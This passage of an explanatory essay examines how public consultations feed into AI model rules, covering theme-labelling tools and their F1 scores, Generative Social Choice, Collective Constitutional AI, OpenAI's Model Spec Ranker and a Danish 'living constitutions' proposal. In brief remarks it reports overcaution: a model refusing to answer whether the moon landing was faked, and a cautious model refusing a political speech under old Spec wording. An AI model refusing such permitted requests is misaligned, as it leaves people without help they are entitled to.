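Both Consult and the reviewers could also label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Consult did this 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. The reviewers sometimes used the label by mistake or to mark a negative response, but they also used it for missing themes they considered important. They later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were dropped when the tool shortened it.

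In a later version, officials choose themes from the long list. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers of a consultation on disability benefits chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses, though that is still about 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main check. Having officials choose the themes probably helped, but this consultation was also on a different subject.

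The Department for Transport, which developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute, has the model list rare themes separately as "golden insights". This is an easy way to keep unusual views from being lost in the shortening step, but people still have to read the second list, and the tool can miss themes entirely. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool found about 75% of the themes human analysts had found in a test where neither side saw the other's work.

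### What the accuracy scores measure

These evaluations use a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepts, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If a reviewer labels a response with themes A, B and C and the tool labels it with A and B, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average this score over all the responses.

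| Tool and material | Did reviewers see the tool's labels first? | F1, tool against people | F1, people against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81 in an earlier evaluation |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Consult, campaign responses on benefits, first phase | Yes | 0.42 and 0.46 | About 0.48 |
| Consult, campaign responses on benefits, second phase | Yes | About 0.86 | Not measured |
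| Transport tool, test questions | No | 0.75 | Not given as F1 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Not given as F1 |

Reviewers often disagree about which themes a response mentions, so no tool could score 1 against every reviewer. The Incubator for AI therefore stresses that in the benefits consultation, Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with one another. The design of the test made this result likely, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

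Every reviewer began with Consult's labels and edited them. Suppose two reviewers each change the labels on 20% of responses at random. Each will match Consult on 80% of responses, but they will match each other on only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), plus any responses they happened to change in the same way. Consult would score higher on agreement than the reviewers, even though their edits were meaningless.

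Seeing the labels first may also persuade reviewers to accept them. The transport tool's scores fit this explanation: it scored 0.93 when people corrected its labels and 0.75 when they had labeled the responses independently. The two tests used different questions, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the effect. The 0.75 is the better guide to how a tool would compare with people working alone. The Department for Transport says that where two people had labeled the same responses, the tool's labels generally matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other, or better.

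Consult's F1 score on the campaign responses, which came through a third-party website, rose from below 0.5 to about 0.86 between two phases of the same exercise. Better themes may explain some of this, but such a large jump suggests that the score depends heavily on the theme list and on who is reviewing, so relying on a single score is risky.

Officials usually care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts. Makinson and colleagues describe Consult's rankings as nearly identical to the reviewers'. In four of the six questions, themes moved less than one place on average. But in the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes swapped. Consult had theme A ahead of theme B by 318 responses to 277, and the reviewers had B ahead by 329 to 250. A minister who looked only at the top theme would have got a different answer depending on which ranking they read. The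 benefits evaluation reasonably excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses from its ranking comparison, because small errors can move a rare theme several places. As a result, the comparison can't detect mistakes about rare views.

Governments will keep using such tools because they save so much time and money. Horton (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. In the two evaluations, reviewers took a median of about 20 seconds per response. At that speed, 22 hours is enough to check about 4,000 responses, or 8% of the total, so how accurately the rest are sorted depends on the theme list and the model.

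### Claude's labels for 81,000 interviews

Anthropic built Claude classifiers that sorted the December 2025 interviews by hopes and worries and labeled each person's overall attitude to AI and their job, if they mentioned one. Claude also picked out representative quotations. Anthropic removed identifying details before a small team of researchers analyzed the results.

The rules for assigning labels had a large effect on the totals. The chart showing where AI had delivered on people's hopes places each person in only one category, and learning accounts for 9.9%. Elsewhere, Anthropic counted everyone who discussed a benefit at any point in the interview, and 30% of participants said they had already learned something with AI's help. For emotional support, the figures are 6.1% and 13%. The two counts should differ somewhat because the chart covers only progress toward a person's stated hope.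 But a reader who saw only the chart would seriously underestimate how many people learn with AI.

Broad categories also group together people who want very different things. "Personal transformation" includes people who wanted mental health support (21% of the category) and people who wanted a romantic connection with AI (5%, or about 550 people). A developer would need very different rules for the two groups. Harms to children and other vulnerable people didn't make the main list of 13 worries because only 3% of participants, about 2,400 people, raised them. A developer deciding how a chatbot should treat teenagers ought to read those interviews first.

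Anthropic's main article on the study doesn't compare Claude's labels with human ones, but the company has published checks of similar work. In *Clio*, a tool for analyzing ordinary Claude conversations, Claude recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. In a separate Anthropic study that sorted emotional conversations, Claude and human raters agreed 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. Both results are encouraging, but neither involved interviews about hopes and fears in 70 languages.

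Accuracy at this level is good enough for common worries but not for rare ones. Suppose 2% of 80,000 people raise a worry, and a classifier catches 85% of them but also wrongly labels 1% of everyone else. It finds 1,360 of the 1,600 real cases and adds 784 false ones, so it reports 2.7% instead of 2%, and more than a third of the interviews it labels don't contain the worry. Reading a few hundred of the labeled transcripts would reveal the problem.

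### Generative Social Choice

One of the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 tried to guarantee that sizable groups would still be represented in the final statements. Their paper, *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), combines language models with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. Voting rules usually need a fixed list of options. In the Brexit referendum, for instance, voters couldn't choose a compromise because none was on the ballot. A language model can write new options and predict what people would think of them, so people don't have to vote on every draft.

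The method produces a slate, a small set of statements chosen to stand for the range of opinion. It asks the model two kinds of question, which the team calls queries:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, given what the person has written.
- A generative query asks for a new statement that suits part of a group. The organizers choose a number r, and the model should write the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

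The statement the model writes depends heavily on r, the number of people it has to please. If r is the size of the whole group, the model has to aim for something that even the least satisfied member can tolerate. If r is 1, it can write exactly what one person thinks and ignore the rest.

Suppose there are 100 participants and the slate will have five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. The program requests a statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible and adds it to the slate. It then predicts how everyone would rate that statement and removes the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, since the statement now represents them. It repeats the process with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

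If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the resulting slate has a property called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. The organizers can match about n/k people to each statement so that, whenever a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement θ or higher, at least one of them rates their own match θ or higher. This holds for any statement that anyone could write, not only those the model proposed.

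The proof starts with any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some statement at θ or higher. In the round when the program first removes a member of this group, the whole group is still waiting, so the model could write that statement. The statement it does write must therefore have an n/k-th highest rating of at least θ. The program then removes the people who rate the written statement highest, so the first group member removed rates it at θ or higher.

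The guarantee requires only one member of the group to get a good match, and it protects only groups above a certain size. Dee is one of six people in the earlier example, so only a slate of six statements would be sure to include her view. If two of the six shared it, a slate of three would guarantee that at least one of them got a statement that suited that person as well as the shared view.

"Balanced" means an equal number of people per statement. Without that condition, a slate could give two statements to one third of the people and one to the other two thirds, as long as everyone liked something on it.

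A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it may not be able to read every answer from a large group. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model sees too few people at a time, no procedure can guarantee representation in every case. But their counterexamples need an enormous number of odd statements, each popular with one arbitrary set of people. If opinions have more structure than that, a random sample is enough. The required sample size grows in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where k is the number of statements in the slate, d measures how complex opinions are, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The formula doesn't include the total number of people, so the method could in principle work for a whole country. However, doubling the number of statements multiplies the required sample by at least 16.

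### The pilot on chatbot personalization

In November 2023, the team tested the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The 100 participants, US residents matched to the population on age, gender and race, answered a survey instead of talking to a chatbot interviewer. They considered three example situations, answered four questions in their own words, and rated how well each of six sample statements captured their full opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4).

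The team tested the discriminative queries by hiding one of a person's six ratings and having GPT-4 predict it from everything else the person had said. The predictions were usually within one step of the real rating.

The generative queries were harder. When the team put a large group's opinions into a single GPT-4 prompt, the statements tended to be bland, probably because they were written to suit everyone. Small changes to the prompt also changed the result. So the team generated several candidates from different subsets of people and used predicted ratings to choose among them. The best approach was to pick a person at random, find the people who agreed with them most, and write a statement for that small group. Four of the five final statements came from such groups.

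Four of the statements were about privacy and control over personal data, and the fifth was about not giving false or misleading information. This repetition matches what people wrote. The team read the answers and found that 72 of the 100 participants mentioned privacy, data security or user control, and another 16 mentioned truthfulness but none of those three topics.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the team matched 20 people to each one. 75% said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18% said "mostly", for the paper's headline figure of 93%. Nobody preferred a statement matched to a different group.

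The result is good, but the statements were easy to like, since few people object to a rule that a chatbot should protect their data. GPT-4 wrote a sample statement that users should always be able to opt out of personalization before it was given anyone's answers, and 49 of the first 100 participants said it captured their opinion perfectly. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the result for the slate, because the two samples read different material before rating and people are more likely to find a match among five statements than in one. A fairer test would compare the slate with five statements that a model writes without reading any answers. If those satisfied 90% of people too, the elaborate procedure would have added little on this topic. Also, the 100 people whose answers produced the slate never rated it.

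Of the seven people who felt less well represented, four didn't trust companies to respect their privacy choices, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. No statement on the slate takes either position. To guarantee a statement for a view held by 3 people in 100, the slate would need at least 34 statements.

The original guarantee also assumes that the model makes no mistakes, but real models do. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), examines how far the guarantee weakens when the model's answers are inexact. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, and the model's statements can fall short of the best possible by up to δ, no procedure can guarantee a result closer than 2β + δ to the ideal. With errors of half a point each on the pilot's scale, that is 1.5 points. A group whose members could all have had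 a statement they rated 4 might then get statements they rate no higher than about 2.5. The guarantee will improve as better models reduce these errors.

### Strong feelings and unfamiliar words

A theme label records that someone mentioned a subject, not how much they cared about it. "I'd quite like a warning" and "never let it talk to my son about this" can each add one to the count for safety. The Inclusive.AI team dealt with this by letting people spend more voting tokens on what mattered most to them. An interview transcript often shows how much someone cared, but a count of themes leaves this out.

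Predicted ratings can also understate strong feelings. In the personalization pilot, GPT-4's average predictions leaned toward the middle of the scale. This didn't affect the slate, because Fish and colleagues needed only the order of the ratings. But an organizer who published such predictions as a measure of public feeling would make the public look more moderate than it is.

Turan and McKenzie warn that training a model to be less offensive could make it misrepresent people whose opinions are widely considered immoral. If a summarizer softens a harsh opinion about immigrants, for example, it misleads the organizers about what participants think. Fish and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 without this kind of training for their predictions, partly because earlier research had found that the trained models lean toward the opinions of certain groups.

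Both British teams checked whether their tools worked less well for some people. The Department for Transport found no systematic differences in accuracy between the demographic groups it looked at. In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of responses, both from people with a disability or health condition and from people without one. The figure was 5.8% for people who preferred not to say whether they had one, a difference the Incubator for AI considers too small to matter in practice.

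These checks make it less likely that the tools miss a whole group's concerns. But a tool could label everyone's answers equally well and still describe them all in officials' vocabulary. The Michigan interviews included terms such as "good time credits" and "prison gerrymandering", which many outsiders don't know. Some readers won't understand a summary that keeps these terms, but if a model replaces them with something vague like "prison reform", the people who used them may not recognize their own point. Regional expressions cause the same problem, and accuracy scores for theme labels don't measure how well a model handles them.

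Researchers could test summaries using answers whose content they already know. They could plant the same objection in 2%, 5% and 20% of the answers to see how common it must be to appear in the summary. They could also rewrite a set of mild opinions in forceful language, or translate standard English answers into Glaswegian. A good summary should change when the opinions become more forceful but not when only the dialect changes.

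### Agreement or disagreement?

Organizers also have to decide what a summary is for. OpenAI listed the tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions among the lessons of its grant program. Collective Dialogues and Recursive Public looked for statements with support across divides, while Generative Social Choice tried to show several positions. The moral graph instead ranks values by which ones people judge wiser.

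The case for consensus is that a chatbot needs a default way of behaving, and millions of people will get it. They are more likely to accept it if people unlike them accept it too. Agreement is also more common than one would expect from political arguments. In Recursive Public's international group, 171 of 389 statements had at least 90% support. A company could act on many of those statements without settling deeper disputes.

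People agree most easily on statements that commit them to very little. Statements written to satisfy everyone tend to be bland, as GPT-4's drafts were in the personalization pilot. On some questions there is hardly any consensus to report. When Devine and colleagues asked young people whether AI should adapt to local cultures, none of the 51 statements reached 90% agreement. A summary limited to points of agreement would have been almost empty and would have hidden the finding that mattered most to a developer.

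A summary that lists opposing positions can make them look evenly matched even when 95% of people hold one of them, so it has to give the share of people who hold each. Someone also still has to choose among the positions, and if that person works for the developer, the public has only supplied the options.

For a consultation about AI behavior, it makes sense to map the disagreements first and look for common ground later, when someone turns the summary into a rule. An organizer who has only a compromise can't recover the five distinct positions behind it. In the doctor example, a developer who knew about Dee's complaint could have the chatbot ask how far away the nearest doctor is before recommending a visit. Ann, Ben and Chloe would probably not object.

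## How does public input become rules for a model, and who decides?

So far, members of the public have supplied votes, rankings and opinions, and developers and researchers at companies and universities have decided which of these become rules. Anthropic and a partner organization used votes on Polis, OpenAI asked people to rank sample replies, and a team at Duke University reused comments from existing datasets. These are the best-documented attempts, and none of them used chatbot interviews. The moral-graph team did interview people, but it has not trained a model on the values they gave.

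### From Polis votes to a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), they recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Each participant had to vote on about 30 statements before adding one. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

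The researchers then turned the statements into principles in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, which left 275. One that they dropped was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything.
2. They ranked the rest by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies together the agreement rates of the opinion groups. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups.
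3. They split the top statements into separate ideas and stopped at 95, the number of ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was already using.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The cutoff came to 0.723, the score a statement gets if about 85% of each group agrees with it. A statement with 80% support in both groups would score 0.64 and be left out. The researchers wanted the two constitutions to contain a similar number of ideas so that training would go smoothly, which is a sensible engineering reason but unrelated to public opinion. A longer list would have included some statements with strong but not overwhelming support.

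Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. In the first stage, the model answers a request, criticizes its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developer uses those choices as feedback for more training.

Huang and colleagues merged duplicate principles because an idea that appears in several principles has more chances to influence this process. But they gave no extra weight to the ideas that people cared about most. The constitution listed principles that participants agreed on but didn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. That was left to the model, even though deciding such trade-offs is much of the difficulty in writing rules for a chatbot.

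### What the trained model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

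| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School math | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings use Elo scores, a system best known from chess, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. With a gap of 22 points, people would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution as the more harmless one about 53% of the time, which is only just enough to rule out chance.

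The bias test checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it doesn't have enough information to answer a question. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about disabled people. But the study compared only two models, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how well either one followed its constitution.

The researchers also gave the models questions from opinion polls. The model with the public's constitution gave answers that were less similar to Americans' opinions, by two or three percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. They think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Judging public input by whether the model ends up sharing people's opinions would count this as a failure, which seems wrong, because the public had asked for an impartial model and apparently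 got one.

The same model answered some factual questions more fully. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

### OpenAI's rankings and the Model Spec Ranker

People can agree on a principle such as "be objective" and still disagree about how it applies. OpenAI's 2025 study started from examples rather than principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each one, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, but they could write in their own language. Nobody asked them follow-up questions about what they wrote, so the study was not an interview.

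OpenAI didn't ask the participants to read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a model that ranks the same four replies according to the Spec. Suppose a man writes that he feels dizzy after taking his heart pills. A participant ranks "call your clinic tonight" first, but the ranker puts a long list of possible causes first. The mismatch could mean that the participant disagrees with the Spec, that the Spec is unclear, or that the ranker applied the Spec incorrectly.

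On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what a chatbot may say, especially political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, the 80% is well above the 50% agreement expected between two random rankings. But the figure is still hard to interpret, because the company's account doesn't include how often participants agreed with one another. If two people typically agree 80% of the time, the ranker did about as well as another person would, but if they typically agree 95% of the time, it did much worse.

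OpenAI also notes that the ranker had earlier training on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. It might have ranked the replies much as people do even if the Spec had been very different. Running the ranker without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the document. If agreement were 78% without it, the study would show much more about the ranker than about whether the public likes OpenAI's rules.

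### Two ways of drafting a change

OpenAI then tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new wording for the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked at cases where people and the ranker differed and proposed changes. The ranker ranked the replies again under each new version, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The proposals overlapped a lot whether OpenAI gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations or single ones.

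In the researcher-led method, a person read the participants' preferences and wrote the proposals. A model then checked whether people's written reasons supported each proposal, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, a user hinted at suicide, and the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize the hint. But the automated method could at least be tried on the reasons of a million people, which are too many for one researcher to read.

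Automation selects the wording that works best with one particular ranker, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might produce different results. A sentence could pass this test because of a quirk in how the ranker processes it, and the next model and the employees who use the Spec could then interpret it differently.

With either method, someone has to guess what general rule a person had in mind when they ranked four replies to one request. OpenAI didn't check these guesses by showing participants the finished proposals, and it lists this among the study's limitations. So nobody knows whether the people whose rankings led to a change would agree that it reflects what they meant.

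### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some of the proposals, postponed others and set aside the rest. OpenAI distinguishes changes of principle from clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended but the wording was loose. It also says a proposal is less likely to succeed if it affects the rules with the most authority.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
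|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whoever or whatever it is about | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more tailored political content | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work |

The AI vendor OwnYourAI quotes the adopted wording. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content, so a cautious model could refuse to write a speech against a named politician. The new rule allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The website LLMBase reports the two proposals that participants supported but OpenAI did not adopt.

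In these examples, the company accepted the public's requests for clearer wording but not its requests for new model behavior. That is roughly what one would expect when a company asks for advice. The refusals aren't necessarily wrong, and there is a good reason for the political one. A participant who sees one reply to one user isn't prompted to consider what happens when a campaign requests a million replies.

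### A preference doesn't reveal its reason

OpenAI asked people to explain their rankings because a ranking alone can be interpreted in too many ways. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In a longer reply, it says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. A person who compared the two preferred the longer one.

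One person chose the longer of two chatbot replies and explained in writing that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. From the choice alone, a model or a developer might infer that people like detailed answers, when the person was objecting to the tone. Acting on that inference would make the chatbot wordier without making it more polite.

The Duke team's method, Grounded Constitutional AI, draws on two kinds of text, neither of which came from chatbot interviews. The first is the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another. The second is survey answers in which people described, before talking to any of the models, what principles an AI system should follow.

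People comparing ordinary replies seldom think about danger because most models already refuse the worst requests, so the team needed survey answers as well as written reasons. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the written reasons and 10.7% of the survey answers. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

A language model rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more general principles. Software groups similar principles, and a language model summarizes the most typical ones in each group. The team then scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each source to form a constitution of ten principles.

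For principles drawn from reasons, a model uses each principle to guess which reply people preferred, and the score is

correct guesses ÷ (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9).

A principle that is relevant to 91 comparisons and predicts 73 of them correctly scores 0.73, while one that is relevant to a single comparison and predicts it correctly scores only 0.1. Adding 9 to the number of relevant comparisons before dividing helps keep out principles that were right by chance on a few comparisons. But it also keeps out rules for rare situations, even serious ones, such as what to say to someone who has taken an overdose.

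Survey answers don't include a preference to guess, so for these principles the score measures how closely the members of a group resemble one another. Bell and colleagues use this as a stand-in for consensus, but it is a very rough one, because a few people who put an odd idea in nearly the same words could form a tighter group than hundreds who support free speech and describe it differently. Bell and colleagues warn against reading their scores as evidence of public support, and say that the affected people should discuss and ratify any constitution the method produces.

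### How people compared the two constitutions

To test the result, the Duke team showed it to 51 people beside a constitution that a model had inferred from preferences alone.

| Question | Chose the grounded constitution | Chose the other | Tie | Share for the grounded one, without ties | Share of all 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% | 78% |
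| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% | 84% |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% | 49% |
| Which could a diverse society accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% | 49% |

The preference is clear despite the small sample, because 41 out of 51 would almost never happen by chance if the true split were even. The published win rates leave out ties, which makes the last two results look stronger than they are. Only about half of the participants rated the grounded constitution higher on coherence or likely acceptance.

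It's less clear that the written reasons made the difference. The rival constitution consists almost entirely of advice on style, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The grounded one has principles on avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. It could draw on the survey of people's values, which the rival method doesn't use. Across the two preference questions, 70 answers mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favored the grounded constitution. Adding five principles from the survey to the rival constitution and repeating the comparison would show whether written reasons contribute anything beyond what the survey adds.

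Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and the difference mostly vanished. For personal agreement, the rival's principles averaged 4.6 out of 5 and the grounded ones 4.4, a gap that could be due to chance. The rival's principles scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that almost nobody objects to a chatbot that answers clearly, and people notice that a list contains nothing about honesty or harm only when they see the whole list. Polis voters judge one statement at a time and OpenAI's participants judged replies, so neither group could easily notice what was missing.

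The team also trained a small open model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and bias. But when the researchers sent them 100 requests designed to provoke bad behavior, they classified 11% of the replies from the model trained on the grounded constitution as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

### Writing disagreement into the document

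All these methods produce a single text that leaves out the views that lost. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026), by four researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, proposes keeping those views. The proposal is for a national AI model, with Denmark as the example, whose constitution citizens and developers would keep revising together. Each provision would carry one of three labels.

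| Label | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion ends without serious objection | A chatbot should not lie about a drug's side effects |
| Contested | Informed people still disagree, along social lines | Whether a chatbot should encourage users in their religion |
| Underdetermined | The document deliberately leaves the matter open | Which country's privacy law applies to a conversation |

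A disagreement counts as contested if it passes three tests. It must survive informed discussion, belong to a recognizable group and not just to scattered individuals, and be about values, since evidence can settle a dispute about facts. For each contested disagreement, the constitution would contain a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a note of who supports each and why. The same committee would write every version, because a minority wording from a different body would probably be worse. Beltoft and colleagues compare the minority wordings to judges' dissenting opinions, which later courts sometimes adopt.

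One woman in the moral-graph trial wanted ChatGPT to encourage faith only among fellow Christians, but the chatbot left out that condition when it wrote her card. Under the Danish proposal, the condition could be kept as a minority wording if enough people shared it, though a model wouldn't have to act on it. For a contested provision, a model might describe the range of views, follow the main wording unless a particular setting calls for another, or pass the question to a person. Most users will presumably get the main wording, so the choice of main wording would still matter a great deal.

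The researchers tested the process in a simulation where 1,000 citizens proposed rules and a committee of 50, half of them developers, accepted or rejected each one. The process withstood attempts to get harmful rules adopted until more than 55% of the citizens were making them. When developers held 75% of the seats, it withstood almost any number of attackers.

But the simulation assumes that every developer acts in good faith, so extra developers can only help. It doesn't address the worry that a company would write rules to suit itself. Its finding about workload is more useful, because citizens who can really propose rules will propose a lot of them. Even with no attackers, the committee, which could handle 20 items a round, had an average of 465 still waiting after 100 rounds.

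### Where each case stands on Arnstein's ladder

Beltoft and colleagues use a scale from S. R. Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". On the lowest rungs, organizers stage an exercise to win approval for decisions they have already made. In the middle, they inform or consult people but don't have to act on what they hear, which Arnstein calls tokenism. At the top, citizens share power as partners, receive delegated authority or have full control.

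| Process | Did the input come from chatbot interviews? | Who had the last word? | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 users | Yes | Anthropic | Consultation |
| Moral-graph trial | Yes | The research team | Consultation, since nobody had to use the graph |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No, from Polis votes | The researchers, within limits | Between consultation and partnership, for one experimental model |
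| OpenAI's 2025 study | No, from rankings and written reasons | OpenAI's reviewers | Consultation |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | No, from existing comments | The researchers | Consultation at most |
| Living constitutions (a proposal) | No, from citizens' proposals and objections | A committee of citizens and developers | Partnership, if the committee's decisions are binding |

Collective Constitutional AI came closest to sharing power with the public. Once a statement had passed moderation, a formula determined its rank, so the researchers couldn't quietly drop an idea because they disliked it. They still wrote the question, moderated the answers and chose the cutoff. The rankings from OpenAI's participants could affect a more important document, the rules for ChatGPT, but the participants had less power because OpenAI's reviewers could decline any proposal.

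"Tokenism" is a harsh word for consultation, which can be useful to everyone involved. Beltoft and colleagues consider it legitimate to ask for opinions without promising to follow them, as long as organizers are clear that they are doing so. They want every process to state which rung it is on and why. By that standard, OpenAI's 2023 grant program did well, since the company said plainly that the results would not bind it.

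### What the companies say they changed

Neither of Anthropic's two main statements on public input in 2026 ties any rule for Claude to its interviews. The June statement describes proposals for government policy as "relevant to these findings", meaning the findings of a separate survey. The proposals include compulsory safety testing by independent bodies and a government power to block dangerous AI systems. The other statement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), lists the interviews, the survey and dozens of in-person focus groups as groundwork for understanding people's concerns. In it, Anthropic promises to report publicly the specific actions it takes in response to the public's questions. This would go beyond consultation if the reports name decisions that the public's questions changed.

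Claude's January 2026 constitution came out weeks after the interviews. According to Beltoft and colleagues, its main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who drew on the knowledge of researchers who had worked with Claude. The 2023 version borrowed from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules written by the AI company DeepMind. The new one relies on its own arguments, addressed to Claude. Beltoft and colleagues find this direction troubling because they think it weakens the link between the document's values and the people who use Claude, and they call the constitution illegitimate.

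That criticism seems too strong as a comparison between the two versions. Nobody asked the public before copying from Apple's terms of service either, and a document that argues for each rule gives outsiders reasons they can dispute, which a bare list doesn't. The criticism is fairer when applied to both versions, because having good reasons for a rule doesn't mean the public has given permission for it.

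In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. New products and problems that employees find in testing also lead to changes. OpenAI doesn't match each change to its source in that account, so readers can't tell how much of the Spec comes from the public.

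OpenAI gives a different reason for the October 2026 update, which it presents as a response to more capable models, not to public demand. It explains that its models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work. This division of responsibility gives no role to people who are affected by a model but don't use it.

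The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style and organized the document around broad values, which could reduce the effect of public input even if OpenAI collects more of it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who have to apply general rules to cases lawmakers never imagined, and asks whose values should guide them when the rules don't settle a case. It's much harder for the public to say how a model should understand "care" than to say whether a sentence about political speeches is clear, and how a model interprets the word may depend more on training than on the document.

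Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun publishing model specs, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

### Few Americans trust the companies to decide

Anthropic's June statement is based on the first Anthropic Public Record, the poll of 51,993 Americans in which curing disease was the most popular hope. The polling firm YouGov ran it with fixed questions and no chatbot interviews. Anthropic (2026) reports that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

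| Institution | Share of Americans who trust it to make these decisions |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result like this about its own industry, but the finding doesn't show that people want to write the rules themselves. The government did only slightly better than the companies, yet 71% of respondents wanted it involved in developing and regulating AI. Given a list of ways to make sure that AI benefits humanity, 47% picked legal liability for AI companies and 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power. These measures would put outside pressure on a company, which inviting people to interviews can't do.

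People who used AI every day, both at work and at home, had more trust in every institution in the survey. So Claude users who agree to an interview are probably more willing than most people to let Anthropic decide the rules.

### Does consultation give companies cover?

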